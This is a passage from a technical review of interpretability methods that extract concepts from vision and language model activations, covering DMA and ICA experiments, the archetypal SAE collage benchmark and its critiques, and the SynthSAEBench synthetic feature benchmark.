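All these networks were VAEs. To test a network trained only for classification, Leemann and colleagues defined eight classes of Shapes3D images by four yes-or-no properties, such as whether the object is a cube or a cylinder. They trained a small classifier with six-dimensional activations and again scored the directions with DCI.

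| Directions | No correlation | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.15 | σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own axes | 0.286 | 0.247 | 0.244 | 0.238 |
| PCA | 0.343 | 0.373 | 0.376 | 0.238 |
| ICA | 0.652 | 0.311 | 0.309 | 0.409 |
| IMA | 0.266 | 0.333 | 0.302 | 0.295 |
| DMA | 0.369 | 0.392 | 0.411 | 0.435 |

Without correlation, ICA scored far higher than the other methods. Training for classification pulls the activations into separate clusters, which are strongly non-Gaussian and therefore suit ICA. ICA's score fell by half at σ = 0.2, and DMA scored highest in all three correlated settings. But DMA's lead over PCA was small at σ = 0.2 and 0.15, and its best score, 0.435, is far from recovery. The experiment is better evidence that correlation can change which method is best than that DMA works on classifiers.

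### Bird photographs

For the final experiment, Leemann and colleagues trained a ResNet50 on CUB-200-2011, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. They searched a 512-dimensional layer for 30 concepts. One DMA concept arranged the birds from black to white.

DCI requires known factor values, which these photographs lack, so the researchers used the dataset's 312 annotated attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. They split each concept into a positive and a negative half, since black and white are separate attributes, and averaged the values over each species. They then matched each half to the attribute with the highest Spearman correlation, which compares only the rank order of the species. The comparison included ACE and ConceptSHAP, which also lacks guarantees.

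| Method | Best concept | Top 10 | Top 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.789 | 0.602 | 0.440 |
| ICA | 0.515 | 0.442 | 0.390 |
| ACE | 0.623 | 0.579 | 0.527 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.655 | 0.596 | 0.545 |
| IMA | 0.657 | 0.601 | 0.535 |
| DMA | 0.701 | 0.626 | 0.559 |

DMA had the highest average for the top 10 and the top 30, though PCA found the single best match. DMA's lead over ConceptSHAP for the top 30 was 0.014, little more than the spread of 0.011 between DMA's own runs.

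The new score does not measure whether a concept contains only one factor, which was the main thing the earlier experiments measured. A concept that mixes white plumage with body size can still correlate well with "primary colour: white", and the score leaves out its correlation with size. Several concepts can also match the same attribute, so a high average does not show that a method found concepts for many different attributes.

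Choosing the best of 312 attributes raises every score. A concept that assigned random values to the 200 species would reach a correlation of about 0.2 with the best of 312 unrelated attributes. Directions chosen at random in a trained network do better, because related species have similar activations and similar attributes. Leemann and colleagues report that PCA and ICA were not much better than random directions.

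Low scores are also ambiguous, because the attributes describe what people notice about birds and the network may use something else. ACE often found backgrounds, which match no attribute, but a classifier may well use water or foliage to recognise a species. Averaging over a species also removes most of the variation in pose and lighting between photographs. The experiment therefore measures agreement with human descriptions of birds more than recovery of the network's factors. Leemann and colleagues call it an initial attempt and leave a better benchmark to future work.

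### Which assumptions hold in large vision models

The guarantees do not strictly cover the bird experiment, because they require as many factors as dimensions and the researchers extracted 30 concepts from 512 dimensions. Superposition causes the opposite mismatch, with more factors than dimensions. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the 768-dimensional activations of DINOv2 with a dictionary of 32,000 atoms, eight of them active at a time. The researchers chose the dictionary's size, but if the network stores even 769 factors, D is no longer invertible and all four guarantees fail.

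Asking DMA or IMA for more concepts would not help. Every row of MJ_f is a weighted sum of the d rows of J_f, where d is the number of dimensions in the layer. At most d non-zero rows of this kind can be perpendicular to one another. Disjoint rows are also perpendicular, so the same limit applies to DMA.

Sparsity can replace the requirement that D be invertible. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, derive a classical result for data in which at most s factors are active at once. If every set of 2s factor directions is linearly independent, the factors are identifiable up to order and scale, even when there are more factors than dimensions. The result also requires that every combination of s factors occur in the data and that the learned directions satisfy the same independence condition, which ordinary SAEs do not enforce.

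ICA can still be useful where its guarantee fails. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that early studies of network activations found ICA no more interpretable than SAEs. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) attributes this partly to software that handles such data poorly. Standard ICA met a strict convergence test on only 2 of the 12 layers of GPT-2 small. Rescaling each activation to length 1 and accepting layers where most directions had converged raised this to 10.

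On three language models, a few ICA directions predicted labelled concepts about as well as a few SAE atoms did. ICA's poor result on birds may therefore be partly due to its implementation. These tests show that the directions are useful, but they don't show that the directions match the true factors.

Linear encoding already failed in some of the small networks. In a β-TCVAE trained on Shapes3D, none of the methods separated shape from size, probably because the network had stored them nonlinearly. Fel and colleagues propose that a DINOv2 activation combines several typical examples, such as a rabbit among animals and brown among colours. Each concept would then be a bounded region of activation space that no single direction could fully describe. Their evidence is indirect, since it comes partly from the geometry of a learned dictionary. Leemann and colleagues allow for local linearity,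 which might help within such a region, but the directions found there may not apply elsewhere.

The lazy encoder is a doubtful assumption even for ordinary image classifiers. For *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) built images from two blocks, one above the other in random order. One block contained a handwritten digit that determined the class, and the other contained a fixed pattern that carried no information about the class. A lazy network would not respond to small changes in the fixed pattern, but the gradients of standard networks highlighted both blocks, apparently because the digit occupied the other position in other training images. Averaging over many images would not remove this error, because it is systematic.

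Shah and colleagues trained some networks to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to their inputs, and these networks responded almost only to the digit. DMA and IMA may therefore suit such networks better, although Leemann and colleagues did not test either method on them.

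## The soft identifiability benchmark: collages of four objects

Nobody can list every factor in a photograph of a bird, so Leemann and colleagues had to compare their concepts with human descriptions. Fel and colleagues also used trained vision models, but they replaced the photographs with collages whose contents they chose. Their soft identifiability benchmark, motivated by the 2019 impossibility theorem, tests whether a method learns a latent for each object in the collages.

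The benchmark was introduced together with the archetypal SAE, an SAE variant whose atoms must stay close to the data. This variant scored far higher than every ordinary SAE and older method in the comparison.

### Twelve sets of objects

Fel and colleagues used the image generator Midjourney to create twelve sets of objects: animals, birds, books, candy, cards, cocktails, flowers, gems, landscapes, planets, potions and watches. Each set contains 9 to 20 objects. For each set, a program assembled 4,000 collages of four objects, half for training and half for testing.

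The researchers run each collage through one of four trained vision models: DINOv2, ResNet50, SigLIP (which learned to match images with captions) or ViT (a transformer trained to classify images). They pool the model's activations into a single vector per collage. The method being tested then learns a dictionary from the training collages, with as many atoms as the set has objects.

The score for object j is

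Accuracyⱼ = max over i and λ of P((zᵢ > λ) = yⱼ)

where zᵢ is the value of latent i, λ is a threshold, and yⱼ is 1 if the object is in the collage and 0 if it is not. For each object, the researchers try every latent at thresholds from the 1st to the 100th percentile of the latent values. They keep the combination that most often gives the right answer about whether the object is present. The score for a set is the average over its objects.

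### Atoms inside the convex hull

During the training of an ordinary SAE, an atom can move anywhere in activation space. In an archetypal SAE (A-SAE), every atom is a weighted average of real activations:

D = WA

The rows of A are the activations. Each row of W contains the weights for one atom, which cannot be negative and must add up to 1, so each atom is a weighted average of the activations. The set of all such averages is called the convex hull of the data. For three activations at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), the hull is the triangle with those corners. An atom could lie at (1, 2), but not at (4, 4) or (−1, 1). The idea comes from archetypal analysis, a method published by Cutler and Breiman in 1994 that describes data as mixtures of extreme examples.

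Fel and colleagues expected this constraint to make training runs agree more closely. In an ordinary SAE, the gradient of the reconstruction error with respect to the dictionary is proportional to

ZᵀZD − ZᵀA

Training moves the dictionary against this gradient. The term ZᵀA pulls each atom towards the activations that use it. The term ZᵀZD depends on the current dictionary and therefore on its random starting values. Fel and colleagues suggest that this term may move atoms away from the data and cause different runs to produce different dictionaries.

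A full version of W would need a column for every activation, and DINOv2 produces more than 250 million of them for ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs. The researchers therefore replaced A with C, a set of 32,000 k-means centroids. Centroids are themselves averages, so they usually miss the extreme points of the data and span a smaller hull. The relaxed version, RA-SAE, makes up for this by letting each atom leave the hull by a small distance:

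D = WC + Λ

where each row of Λ is the offset of one atom and δ limits its length. With δ = 0, the RA-SAE is an A-SAE.

On DINOv2 with 2,000 atoms, the RA-SAE explained 89.3 per cent of the variance and the TopK SAE explained 89.5 per cent. The RA-SAE's run-to-run stability was 0.93, compared with 0.54 for the TopK SAE.

The paper also proves a limit on how much two archetypal dictionaries can differ, but this limit is too loose to explain the result. For two runs on the same data, the limit is 2√k‖A‖, where k is the number of atoms and ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries of A. Any two dictionaries inside the hull satisfy it, because an average of activations cannot be longer than the longest activation. The proof does not show that separate runs approach the same dictionary.

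### Results on the collages

The table shows each main method's average score over the twelve sets. Semi-NMF is a version of NMF that accepts activations with negative values.

| Method | DINOv2 | ResNet50 | SigLIP | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 0.768 | 0.762 | 0.768 | 0.770 |
| PCA | 0.798 | 0.829 | 0.806 | 0.808 |
| ICA | 0.809 | 0.837 | 0.824 | 0.827 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.830 | 0.833 | 0.836 | 0.842 |
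| TopK SAE | 0.814 | 0.815 | 0.829 | 0.833 |
| A-SAE | 0.948 | 0.963 | 0.960 | 0.962 |
| RA-SAE | 0.945 | 0.960 | 0.959 | 0.959 |

Ordinary SAEs were no better than older methods, and Semi-NMF beat the TopK SAE on all four models. The A-SAE outscored every non-archetypal method in all 48 combinations of vision model and object set. Its smallest lead was on cocktails with DINOv2, where it scored 0.890 and Semi-NMF scored 0.852.

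### The score of a latent that never fires

Fel and colleagues do not report what a useless dictionary would score, so it is unclear whether an average of 0.814 is fairly good recovery. The calculations below are not in their paper but follow from its formula.

At the 100th percentile, no latent value exceeds the threshold, so the rule always answers that the object is absent. This rule is available for every dictionary, and it is right whenever the object really is absent. If each collage contains four different objects out of c, the rule has an average accuracy of

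1 − 4/c

which is 0.56 for 9 objects and 0.80 for 20. No dictionary can score below this floor. If a collage could contain the same object more than once, the floor would be (1 − 1/c)⁴, or 0.62 for 9 objects and 0.81 for 20.

Judging by the published scores, each collage must contain four different flowers. The lowest flower score is 0.610, from a variant of NMF on ResNet50, and no score could be below 0.62 if objects were repeated. The set can have at most 10 flowers, since with 11 the lowest possible score would be 0.64.

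Only cocktails, gems and potions have no score below 0.80, so at least one of these sets must have 20 objects. The lowest score for gems is 0.811. If there are 10 flowers and 20 gems, the weakest method on each set is 0.01 above its floor. The gap of 0.20 between those two scores would then come almost entirely from the number of objects in each set, rather than from how well the methods worked.

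Rescaling the scores makes the sets easier to compare. Subtracting the floor and dividing by 1 minus the floor gives 0 to a dictionary that detects nothing and 1 to a perfect one. The table shows the rescaled scores for DINOv2, again assuming 10 flowers and 20 gems.

| Method | Flowers | Flowers, rescaled | Gems | Gems, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 0.667 | 0.17 | 0.814 | 0.07 |
| TopK SAE | 0.773 | 0.43 | 0.850 | 0.25 |
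| A-SAE | 0.959 | 0.90 | 0.959 | 0.80 |

The TopK SAE's raw score is higher on gems than on flowers, but after rescaling it does much better on flowers. The A-SAE has the same raw score on both sets, but it eliminates 90 per cent of the never-firing rule's errors on flowers and 80 per cent on gems. Rescaling also makes the A-SAE's lead look larger, so the floor is not evidence against the A-SAE. The ordinary SAE does much worse after rescaling than its raw score suggests.

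Some later work corrects for such a baseline. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) score how well latents match labelled concepts, then subtract the score of an SAE with random weights. This adjusts for larger dictionaries matching concepts better by chance, which would also matter on the collages if researchers used dictionaries of different sizes.

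### Merged objects and built-in disadvantages

The formula uses the best latent for each object separately, so one latent can count for several objects. Suppose a set has 20 gems, and one latent fires whenever a collage contains a ruby or a sapphire. As a ruby detector, it is wrong only when there is a sapphire but no ruby, which happens in 17 per cent of collages. It therefore scores 0.83 for rubies, and likewise for sapphires. A dictionary that merged all 20 gems into ten such pairs and never used its other ten latents would also score 0.83, close to the TopK SAE's 0.85.

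The A-SAE's score of 0.96 allows for less merging. Even if all its errors came from pairs of this kind, only about a quarter of the gems could be in such a pair. Most of the gems must therefore have had largely separate latents.

The benchmark puts some of the older methods at a disadvantage. K-means assigns each collage to one cluster, although every collage contains four objects. With 20 clusters of equal size, a cluster made up entirely of collages with rubies would include only a quarter of all such collages. Even if every gem had a cluster like this, the score would be 0.85. PCA and ICA are at a disadvantage because the signs of their latents are arbitrary, and the formula gives a higher score only to latents that rise when an object appears. A latent that falls whenever a ruby appears could identify every ruby and still score no higher than the floor. Fel and colleagues may have corrected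 the signs in their code, but the published formula doesn't include this correction.

### How the collages differ from ordinary photographs

The benchmark gives every method the correct number of concepts, which nobody knows for a real network. It also does not test recovery under superposition, because even 20 objects are far fewer than DINOv2's 768 dimensions. Klotz and colleagues add that the collages lack the visual richness of real scenes, which may make them less useful for evaluating larger SAEs.

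Pooling also makes the task different from ordinary concept extraction. When Fel and colleagues train SAEs on photographs, they use the activation of each patch, and a patch may show only part of one object. On the collages, the SAE receives one vector that combines all four objects.

This design may suit archetypal SAEs especially well. Suppose the pooled activation is the average of four vectors, one for each object, and the researchers subtract the mean over all collages. If the program combined the objects at random, the average of all collages that contain a ruby points exactly in the direction from the average gem to the ruby, because the other gems appear equally often alongside it and their effects cancel out. That average lies inside the convex hull, so the constraint allows exactly the atom needed to represent the ruby.

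In real photographs, other factors do not cancel out as well. Wheels often appear with cars and roads, so the average activation of photographs with wheels also reflects cars and roads. A weighted average could still isolate wheels if the data included enough unusual examples, but the hull constraint alone does not favor that average. A version of the benchmark in which some objects usually appeared together would show whether the A-SAE keeps its lead. Träuble and colleagues found that correlating two factors was enough to reverse the ranking of two VAEs.

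### Directions from real classifiers

Fel and colleagues also ran a plausibility test, which needs no artificial images. The last layer of an image classifier has one vector of weights per class, and the classifier uses it to calculate how strongly an image supports that class. The test finds the atom closest to each of these vectors:

Plausibility = (1/c) Σᵢ maxⱼ ⟨vᵢ, Dⱼ⟩

Here c is the number of classes, vᵢ is the weight vector of class i and Dⱼ is atom j. For vectors of length 1, the product ⟨vᵢ, Dⱼ⟩ is their cosine similarity. A score of 1 means that every class has an atom pointing in the same direction as its weight vector.

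The table gives the results for the smallest and largest dictionaries. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network. The RA-SAE column uses δ = 1, the loosest setting.

| Network | Atoms | TopK SAE | A-SAE | RA-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 512 | 0.168 | 0.217 | 0.117 |
| ConvNeXt | 32,000 | 0.168 | 0.400 | 0.558 |
| ResNet50 | 512 | 0.230 | 0.592 | 0.615 |
| ResNet50 | 32,000 | 0.313 | 0.613 | 0.621 |
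| ViT | 512 | 0.132 | 0.208 | 0.150 |
| ViT | 32,000 | 0.294 | 0.372 | 0.501 |

With 32,000 atoms, both archetypal versions were closer to the class directions than the TopK SAE was on all three networks. The choice of δ mattered for small dictionaries. On ConvNeXt with 512 atoms, the RA-SAE with δ = 1 did worse than the TopK SAE, while the A-SAE did better. Increasing the number of atoms did not raise the TopK SAE's score on ConvNeXt. Its score of 0.168 is not far above chance, since 32,000 random directions would score about 0.09 in the 2,048 dimensions that Fel and colleagues give for this network.

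Unlike the collages, the plausibility test relies on class directions that the network learned from photographs and uses to produce its output, so the result cannot be due to unrealistic images. But it is less clear what the correct dictionary would be. An ImageNet class such as "rabbit" may combine many concepts, including ears, fur and paws, and a dictionary that separated these concepts perfectly might have no single atom close to the class direction.

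Even if each class were a single concept, a perfect dictionary could score below 1. When two concepts' directions aren't perpendicular, the best weights for reading one concept from an activation differ from the direction in which the network stores it. For example, suppose a network stores one concept along (1, 0) and another along (0.6, 0.8). To detect the first concept without responding to the second, a classifier needs weights perpendicular to (0.6, 0.8), such as (0.8, −0.6). The cosine similarity between these weights and the first concept's direction is only 0.8.

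The test also allows several classes to share an atom. On ResNet50, the A-SAE already scored 0.592 with 512 atoms, too few for every class to have its own. Using 32,000 atoms raised the score by only 0.021. A score of about 0.6 on this network therefore does not show that the dictionary separated the classes.

Finally, the atoms of an archetypal SAE start as cluster centroids. The centroid of a cluster of activations from one class may already point roughly towards that class's weights. The comparison does not include the centroids, so it does not show how much of the alignment was there before training.

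### Runs that start from the same dictionary

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, argue that the starting dictionary also explains the stability of archetypal SAEs. In the code, W begins as an identity matrix and the offsets begin at zero, so each atom starts at one centroid. Fel and colleagues used the same centroids for every run, so their archetypal runs all begin with the same dictionary, while ordinary SAEs begin with different random ones. The archetypal runs still differ in the encoder's starting values and the order of the training data.

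Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, where two runs agree at the end, from stabilisation, where they start apart and move towards the same solution. Only stabilisation suggests that the data determine the dictionary. Two runs that start with the same dictionary can agree because their atoms have not moved far.

To separate the effect of the constraint from that of the starting point, they trained SAEs on DINOv2 activations from Fel and colleagues' public example notebook. They repeated the experiment on a middle layer of Pythia-160m, a small language model. They measured the distance between two runs as 1 minus the average cosine similarity after Hungarian matching, so lower values mean more stable dictionaries. The table also gives R², the share of variance explained.

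| SAE | Starting dictionary | DINOv2: distance | DINOv2: R² | Pythia: distance | Pythia: R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Random | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal | Centroids | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Archetypal, hull constraint removed | Centroids | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |
| TopK | Centroids | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

Starting the TopK SAE from the centroids made it more stable than the archetypal SAE on both models. It also reconstructed the activations better. The last two rows are identical because an archetypal SAE without the hull constraint or the limit on its offsets is the same model as a TopK SAE started from centroids. In these experiments, adding the constraint to the shared start made the runs less similar to each other.

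In a further experiment on Pythia, Brzozowski and Chung tested stabilisation directly. They gave each run a different random starting dictionary and measured the distance from each atom to the closest atom in the other run. After 50 million tokens (pieces of text), the average distance was about 0.17 for TopK SAEs. For archetypal SAEs it had fallen from 0.88 to about 0.35, so those runs also moved towards each other, but more slowly. Part of the difference may come from how the archetypal runs started. Random weights over thousands of centroids place every atom near the overall average, which may be an unusually poor starting point.

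Throughout this experiment, the distance between archetypal runs with the usual shared start stayed close to zero. In the earlier ablation on the same layer, such runs ended 0.170 apart. The figures are not directly comparable, because the two experiments used different texts and training lengths and the ablation required one-to-one matches, but the shared start does not always keep the dictionaries identical.

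### Cosine similarity without centring

Brzozowski and Chung also criticise Fel and colleagues for measuring stability with cosine similarity, which compares directions from the origin. If all activations lie far from the origin on the same side, their centroids point in similar directions even when they represent different things. The average cosine similarity between pairs of DINOv2 centroids was 0.298 before Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean activation, and about 0 afterwards.

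Fel and colleagues write that they standardised the activations, which would have removed this offset. But Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the example notebook or the accompanying software library, so they conclude that the notebook's stability figures include the offset. The collage scores are indirect evidence that Fel and colleagues did subtract the mean there. PCA subtracts the mean before looking for directions and plain singular value decomposition (SVD) does not, yet the two methods score almost identically on the collages. However, the SVD code may have subtracted the mean itself.

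The offset is probably the smaller of the two problems. If it gave unrelated atoms an average cosine similarity of 0.298, a measured stability of 0.927 would correspond to roughly 0.90 after centring, still far above the TopK SAE's 0.54. The shared starting dictionary could explain much more of the difference.

It is unclear how far the ablation applies to the original results. The DINOv2 activations came from a single class of photographs, rabbits, and Brzozowski and Chung did not vary settings such as the number of atoms. They trained for 20 epochs, or passes through the data, whereas Fel and colleagues trained on all of ImageNet for 50. With more varied data and longer training, atoms might move further from the centroids, and the constraint might matter more. But even if the results differ at that scale, the original comparison changed the starting point and the constraint together, so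 it cannot show which of them made the dictionaries stable.

### The control missing from the collage test

Brzozowski and Chung tested stability, not the collage score, so their critique does not refute the A-SAE's result on the collages. The collage score compares latents with known objects, and even perfect agreement between two dictionaries does not raise it. Brzozowski and Chung also leave open whether the archetypal constraint has benefits other than stability.

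However, the starting point could have helped on the collages too. If a k-means cluster contains mostly collages with a ruby, its centroid points roughly in the ruby's direction. An SAE that starts there has less to learn than one that starts with random atoms, especially with only 2,000 training collages. The low score of k-means does not rule this out, because k-means assigns each collage to a single cluster. Its centroids could therefore be good atoms even though its codes are poor.

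The missing control is a TopK SAE that starts from the same centroids as the A-SAE. If it also scored about 0.95, the starting point would explain the result, and the hull constraint would be unnecessary. If it stayed near 0.81, the constraint itself would probably be responsible. Adding this control would require only a small change, since Brzozowski and Chung have already trained such an SAE on other activations. Starting archetypal SAEs from random weights would complete the comparison.

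Later work on stability does not fill this gap. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) list the convex-hull constraint among earlier attempts to make dictionaries more consistent. They note that these studies used different dictionary sizes, sparsity levels and training procedures, so their gains are hard to compare. Their own tests on artificial activations include six types of SAE, but no archetypal one.

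Across those tests, methods whose runs agreed more closely also recovered the true factors better. The correlation between stability and recovery was 0.90 for dictionaries and 0.99 for codes. This supports using stability as a rough guide to recovery when separate runs start from different dictionaries. Fel and colleagues' archetypal runs did not start from different dictionaries.

### A later test with collages

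Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, adapted the collage design to explain why a vision model treats two images as similar. Their collages are two-by-two grids of pictures from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They used one picture per class so that replacing one object with another would always have the same effect. They trained three types of SAE on 2,000 collages, using activations from six vision models.

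One experiment compares two collages that differ in a single object, such as a cat in one and a truck in the other. Roberts and colleagues subtract the cat's atom from the first activation and add the truck's atom, then do the reverse to the second. The edited pair should be as similar as the original pair, because the collages have only swapped objects. For all three types of SAE, the median difference in cosine similarity was within 10 per cent, which they take as evidence that the atoms represent the objects.

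As on the original benchmark, a latent that never fires scores well. If the code values for the cat and the truck are both zero, the edit changes nothing and the similarity stays the same, so the dictionary would get a perfect result without representing either object.

Roberts and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment by removing the objects that two collages had in common from only one of the two activations, which should make the activations less similar. Cosine similarity fell in 91 to 95 per cent of pairs. The fall averaged 7 per cent for identical collages and 21 per cent for the least similar ones. The atoms therefore affect the measured similarity, although removing other atoms might also have lowered it.

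## SynthSAEBench: artificial activations with 16,384 known features

The main uncertainty in the collage test is how the vision model represents the objects. Researchers avoid this uncertainty when they build the activation vectors themselves. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) turned this approach into a standard benchmark with features that overlap, vary in frequency and depend on one another.

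### Earlier toy datasets

In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (Conjecture, 2022), Sharkey, Braun and Millidge tested whether a simple autoencoder with a sparsity penalty could find features in superposition. They drew twice as many random feature directions as there were dimensions and made each activation a weighted sum of a few of them. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. The autoencoder recovered the directions almost completely, even with up to eight times as many atoms as features. This slightly surprised the researchers, who had thought it might find other directions that reconstructed the data well.

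Recovery depended on the strength of the sparsity penalty, which could vary by nearly a factor of ten. With a weaker penalty, the SAE still reconstructed the data but learned the wrong directions. On a small language model, the results looked so different that the researchers could not tell whether they had found the true features. *Replication*, a later post that repeated the toy experiment, describes the method as struggling on real models.

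Sharkey and his colleagues also looked for ways to tell, without ground truth, whether a dictionary had recovered the true features. One idea was to compare dictionaries of different sizes, since only correct dictionaries should agree with one another. This is an early form of the run-to-run stability test and has the same weakness.

Later toy datasets often had fewer than ten independent features. Others were each made for a single paper on hierarchy or correlation, so their results were hard to compare.

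### How the generator builds an activation

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso first choose a direction for each of 16,384 features. They draw random vectors of length 1 in 768 dimensions and use gradient descent to push them slightly further apart. The directions still overlap, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.15 between a feature and its closest neighbour. They estimate that a billion features would overlap about as much in Gemma-2-2B.

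Next, each feature gets a firing rate, the share of inputs in which it is active. Rates range from 40 per cent for the most common feature to 0.05 per cent for the rarest. Before the rates are rescaled to this range, the rate of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/√i. This is a flatter version of Zipf's law, under which the i-th most common word in a text has a frequency proportional to 1/i.

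For every new activation, the generator draws one Gaussian number per feature. Feature i fires if its number exceeds

τᵢ = Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ)

where pᵢ is its firing rate and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. The threshold is 0.25 for a rate of 40 per cent and 3.29 for a rate of 0.05 per cent. The Gaussian numbers are correlated because they all depend partly on the same 25 random variables. Some features therefore fire together more often than chance, while each keeps its own rate.

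These correlations are weak. The published formulas imply that the correlation between two features' Gaussian numbers usually lies between −0.1 and 0.1. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised the correlation setting to 2.5 times its standard value, F1 fell only slightly. But their procedure shrinks all correlations when the setting gets too high, so most would still stay within about ±0.16. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about the effect of correlations as strong as those that made VAEs merge two factors.

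Stronger dependence comes from a hierarchy of 128 trees. Each tree branches four ways for three levels below its root, so it has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 features. Together the trees contain 10,880 features, and the other 5,504 belong to no tree. A child can fire only if its parent fires, just as "dog" implies "animal". At most one child of each parent can fire at a time, just as an animal cannot be both a dog and a bird.

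These rules would make the lower features too rare, so the generator raises their probabilities in advance. If a parent fires on 10 per cent of inputs and its child should fire on 2 per cent, the generator gives the child a 20 per cent chance of firing when the parent is active. It also corrects for competition between siblings.

Every feature that fires gets a random strength, which averages from 4 for rare features to 5 for common ones. A child's strength rises and falls with its parent's. If a parent with an average strength of 5 fires at 6, a child whose random strength was 4.5 fires at 4.5 × 6/5 = 5.4.

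The activation is the sum

a = Σᵢ cᵢdᵢ + b

where cᵢ is the strength of feature i, or 0 if it does not fire, dᵢ is its direction and b is a small constant vector. On average, 34 features fire at once. The vectors have an average length of 28, which matches a layer of the language model Pythia-160m.

Because the features' directions overlap, measuring an activation along one of them also picks up parts of the other active features. By a rough calculation, their combined effect is typically about 28/√768 ≈ 1. An active feature adds 4 or 5, so it usually stands out. But a detector with a threshold of 3 would respond by mistake on about 0.13 per cent of inputs, more than twice as often as the rarest feature fires. Raising the threshold to 4 would remove nearly all these mistakes but miss about half of the feature's real appearances.

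### Five types of SAE

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with 4,096 atoms, a quarter of the number of features, because they expect real language models to contain more features than any SAE has atoms. About 25 of the 34 features active on an average input are among the 4,096 most common. The other nine or so would have no atom of their own even if the SAE learned the 4,096 most common features perfectly.

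They trained five types of SAE on 200 million activations each:

- The standard SAE penalises the sum of its code values, which researchers call an L1 penalty.
- The JumpReLU SAE sets a code value to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that atom.
- The BatchTopK SAE keeps the largest code values in a whole batch, so some inputs can use more atoms than others.
- The Matryoshka SAE is a BatchTopK SAE that must also reconstruct the data from its first 128, 512 or 2,048 atoms alone. This encourages the early atoms to learn common, general features.
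- The Matching Pursuit SAE has no separate encoder and selects its atoms one after another.

The table gives average results for SAEs with 25 active atoms per input, taken from the documentation of Decode Research's *SynthSAEBench*. MCC here is the average cosine similarity after one-to-one matching.

| SAE | F1 | MCC | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
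| JumpReLU | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Standard (L1) | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.84 |

How well these SAEs reconstructed the activations was a poor guide to how well they recovered the known features. The Matching Pursuit SAE explained the most variance but had the lowest F1. The Matryoshka SAE had the highest F1 and MCC, but it explained less variance than three of the others.

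All five SAEs learned something about the true directions, since random atoms would have an MCC of at most about 0.15. An SAE with 4,096 atoms probably can't reach a perfect score. When Chanin gave a decoder of that size the true feature strengths, so that it only had to learn the directions, its MCC was about 0.87. An atom can improve reconstruction by tilting towards features that have no atom of their own.

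Neither score measures how much of the full feature set an SAE covers. MCC averages over the 4,096 matched pairs, so the 12,288 unmatched features do not lower it. F1 averages over latents. Each latent is compared with the feature closest to its atom, so two latents may be compared with the same feature. The Matching Pursuit SAE matched only 83 per cent as many distinct features as it had latents.

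### More active atoms, more false alarms

When an SAE activates more atoms per input, it detects more of the features that are present, so recall rises. Precision falls because more atoms fire when their feature is absent. For BatchTopK, going from 20 to 25 active atoms lowered F1 from 0.82 to 0.73 because atoms fired at the wrong times more often. MCC stayed at about 0.75, so the directions were about as accurate as before.

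The best number of active atoms can be lower than the true number of active features because of feature absorption. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with one latent for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Both should activate whenever "short" appears. But the SAE can use one fewer active latent by adding the "starts with S" direction to the atom for "short", and the more general latent then doesn't activate on that word. Every parent and child in SynthSAEBench's trees gives the SAE the same way to reduce the number of active latents.

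The Matryoshka SAE's lead also depends on this setting. With 20 active atoms, its F1 was only 0.04 above BatchTopK's, and its MCC was slightly lower (0.746 against 0.753). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute its weakness at low settings to atoms that almost never fire. In another variant, where the strengths of all features varied much more, the standard SAE had the highest MCC of the five types.

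No SAE came close to matching logistic regression classifiers trained on the activations with labels. These classifiers reached an average F1 of 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contain enough information to detect nearly every appearance. The comparison somewhat favours the classifiers, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned a separate threshold for each one but counted any SAE latent above zero as active. Tuning thresholds for the SAEs as well could close some of the gap.

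### Why Matching Pursuit rebuilds better and recovers less

An ordinary SAE computes all its code values in one step. A Matching Pursuit SAE starts with the whole activation as its remainder r and repeats two operations:

1. Select the atom w with the largest product w·r.
2. Subtract the part of the remainder that lies along this atom, so that r becomes r − (w·r)w.

After 25 rounds, the SAE has used at most 25 atoms. Each choice takes the earlier ones into account, which should help when atoms overlap. But the procedure selects whichever atom best fits the remainder, and it cannot distinguish a remainder left by a missed feature from one left by a small error in an atom it has already used.

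To test the effect of superposition, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso kept the 16,384 features and varied the number of dimensions between 256 and 1,536. As the number of dimensions fell, the features overlapped more and the other SAEs explained less variance. The Matching Pursuit SAE explained more, but its MCC and F1 fell. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that it fits the accidental overlap between features without learning the features themselves.

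A calculation that is not in the paper supports this reading. If the 4,096 atoms were random and unrelated to the features, 25 rounds of matching pursuit would explain less than a quarter of an arbitrary vector's variance in 1,536 dimensions, but more than half in 256. With so many atoms in 256 dimensions, one always points roughly in the right direction. Reconstruction can therefore be better in fewer dimensions without any learning.

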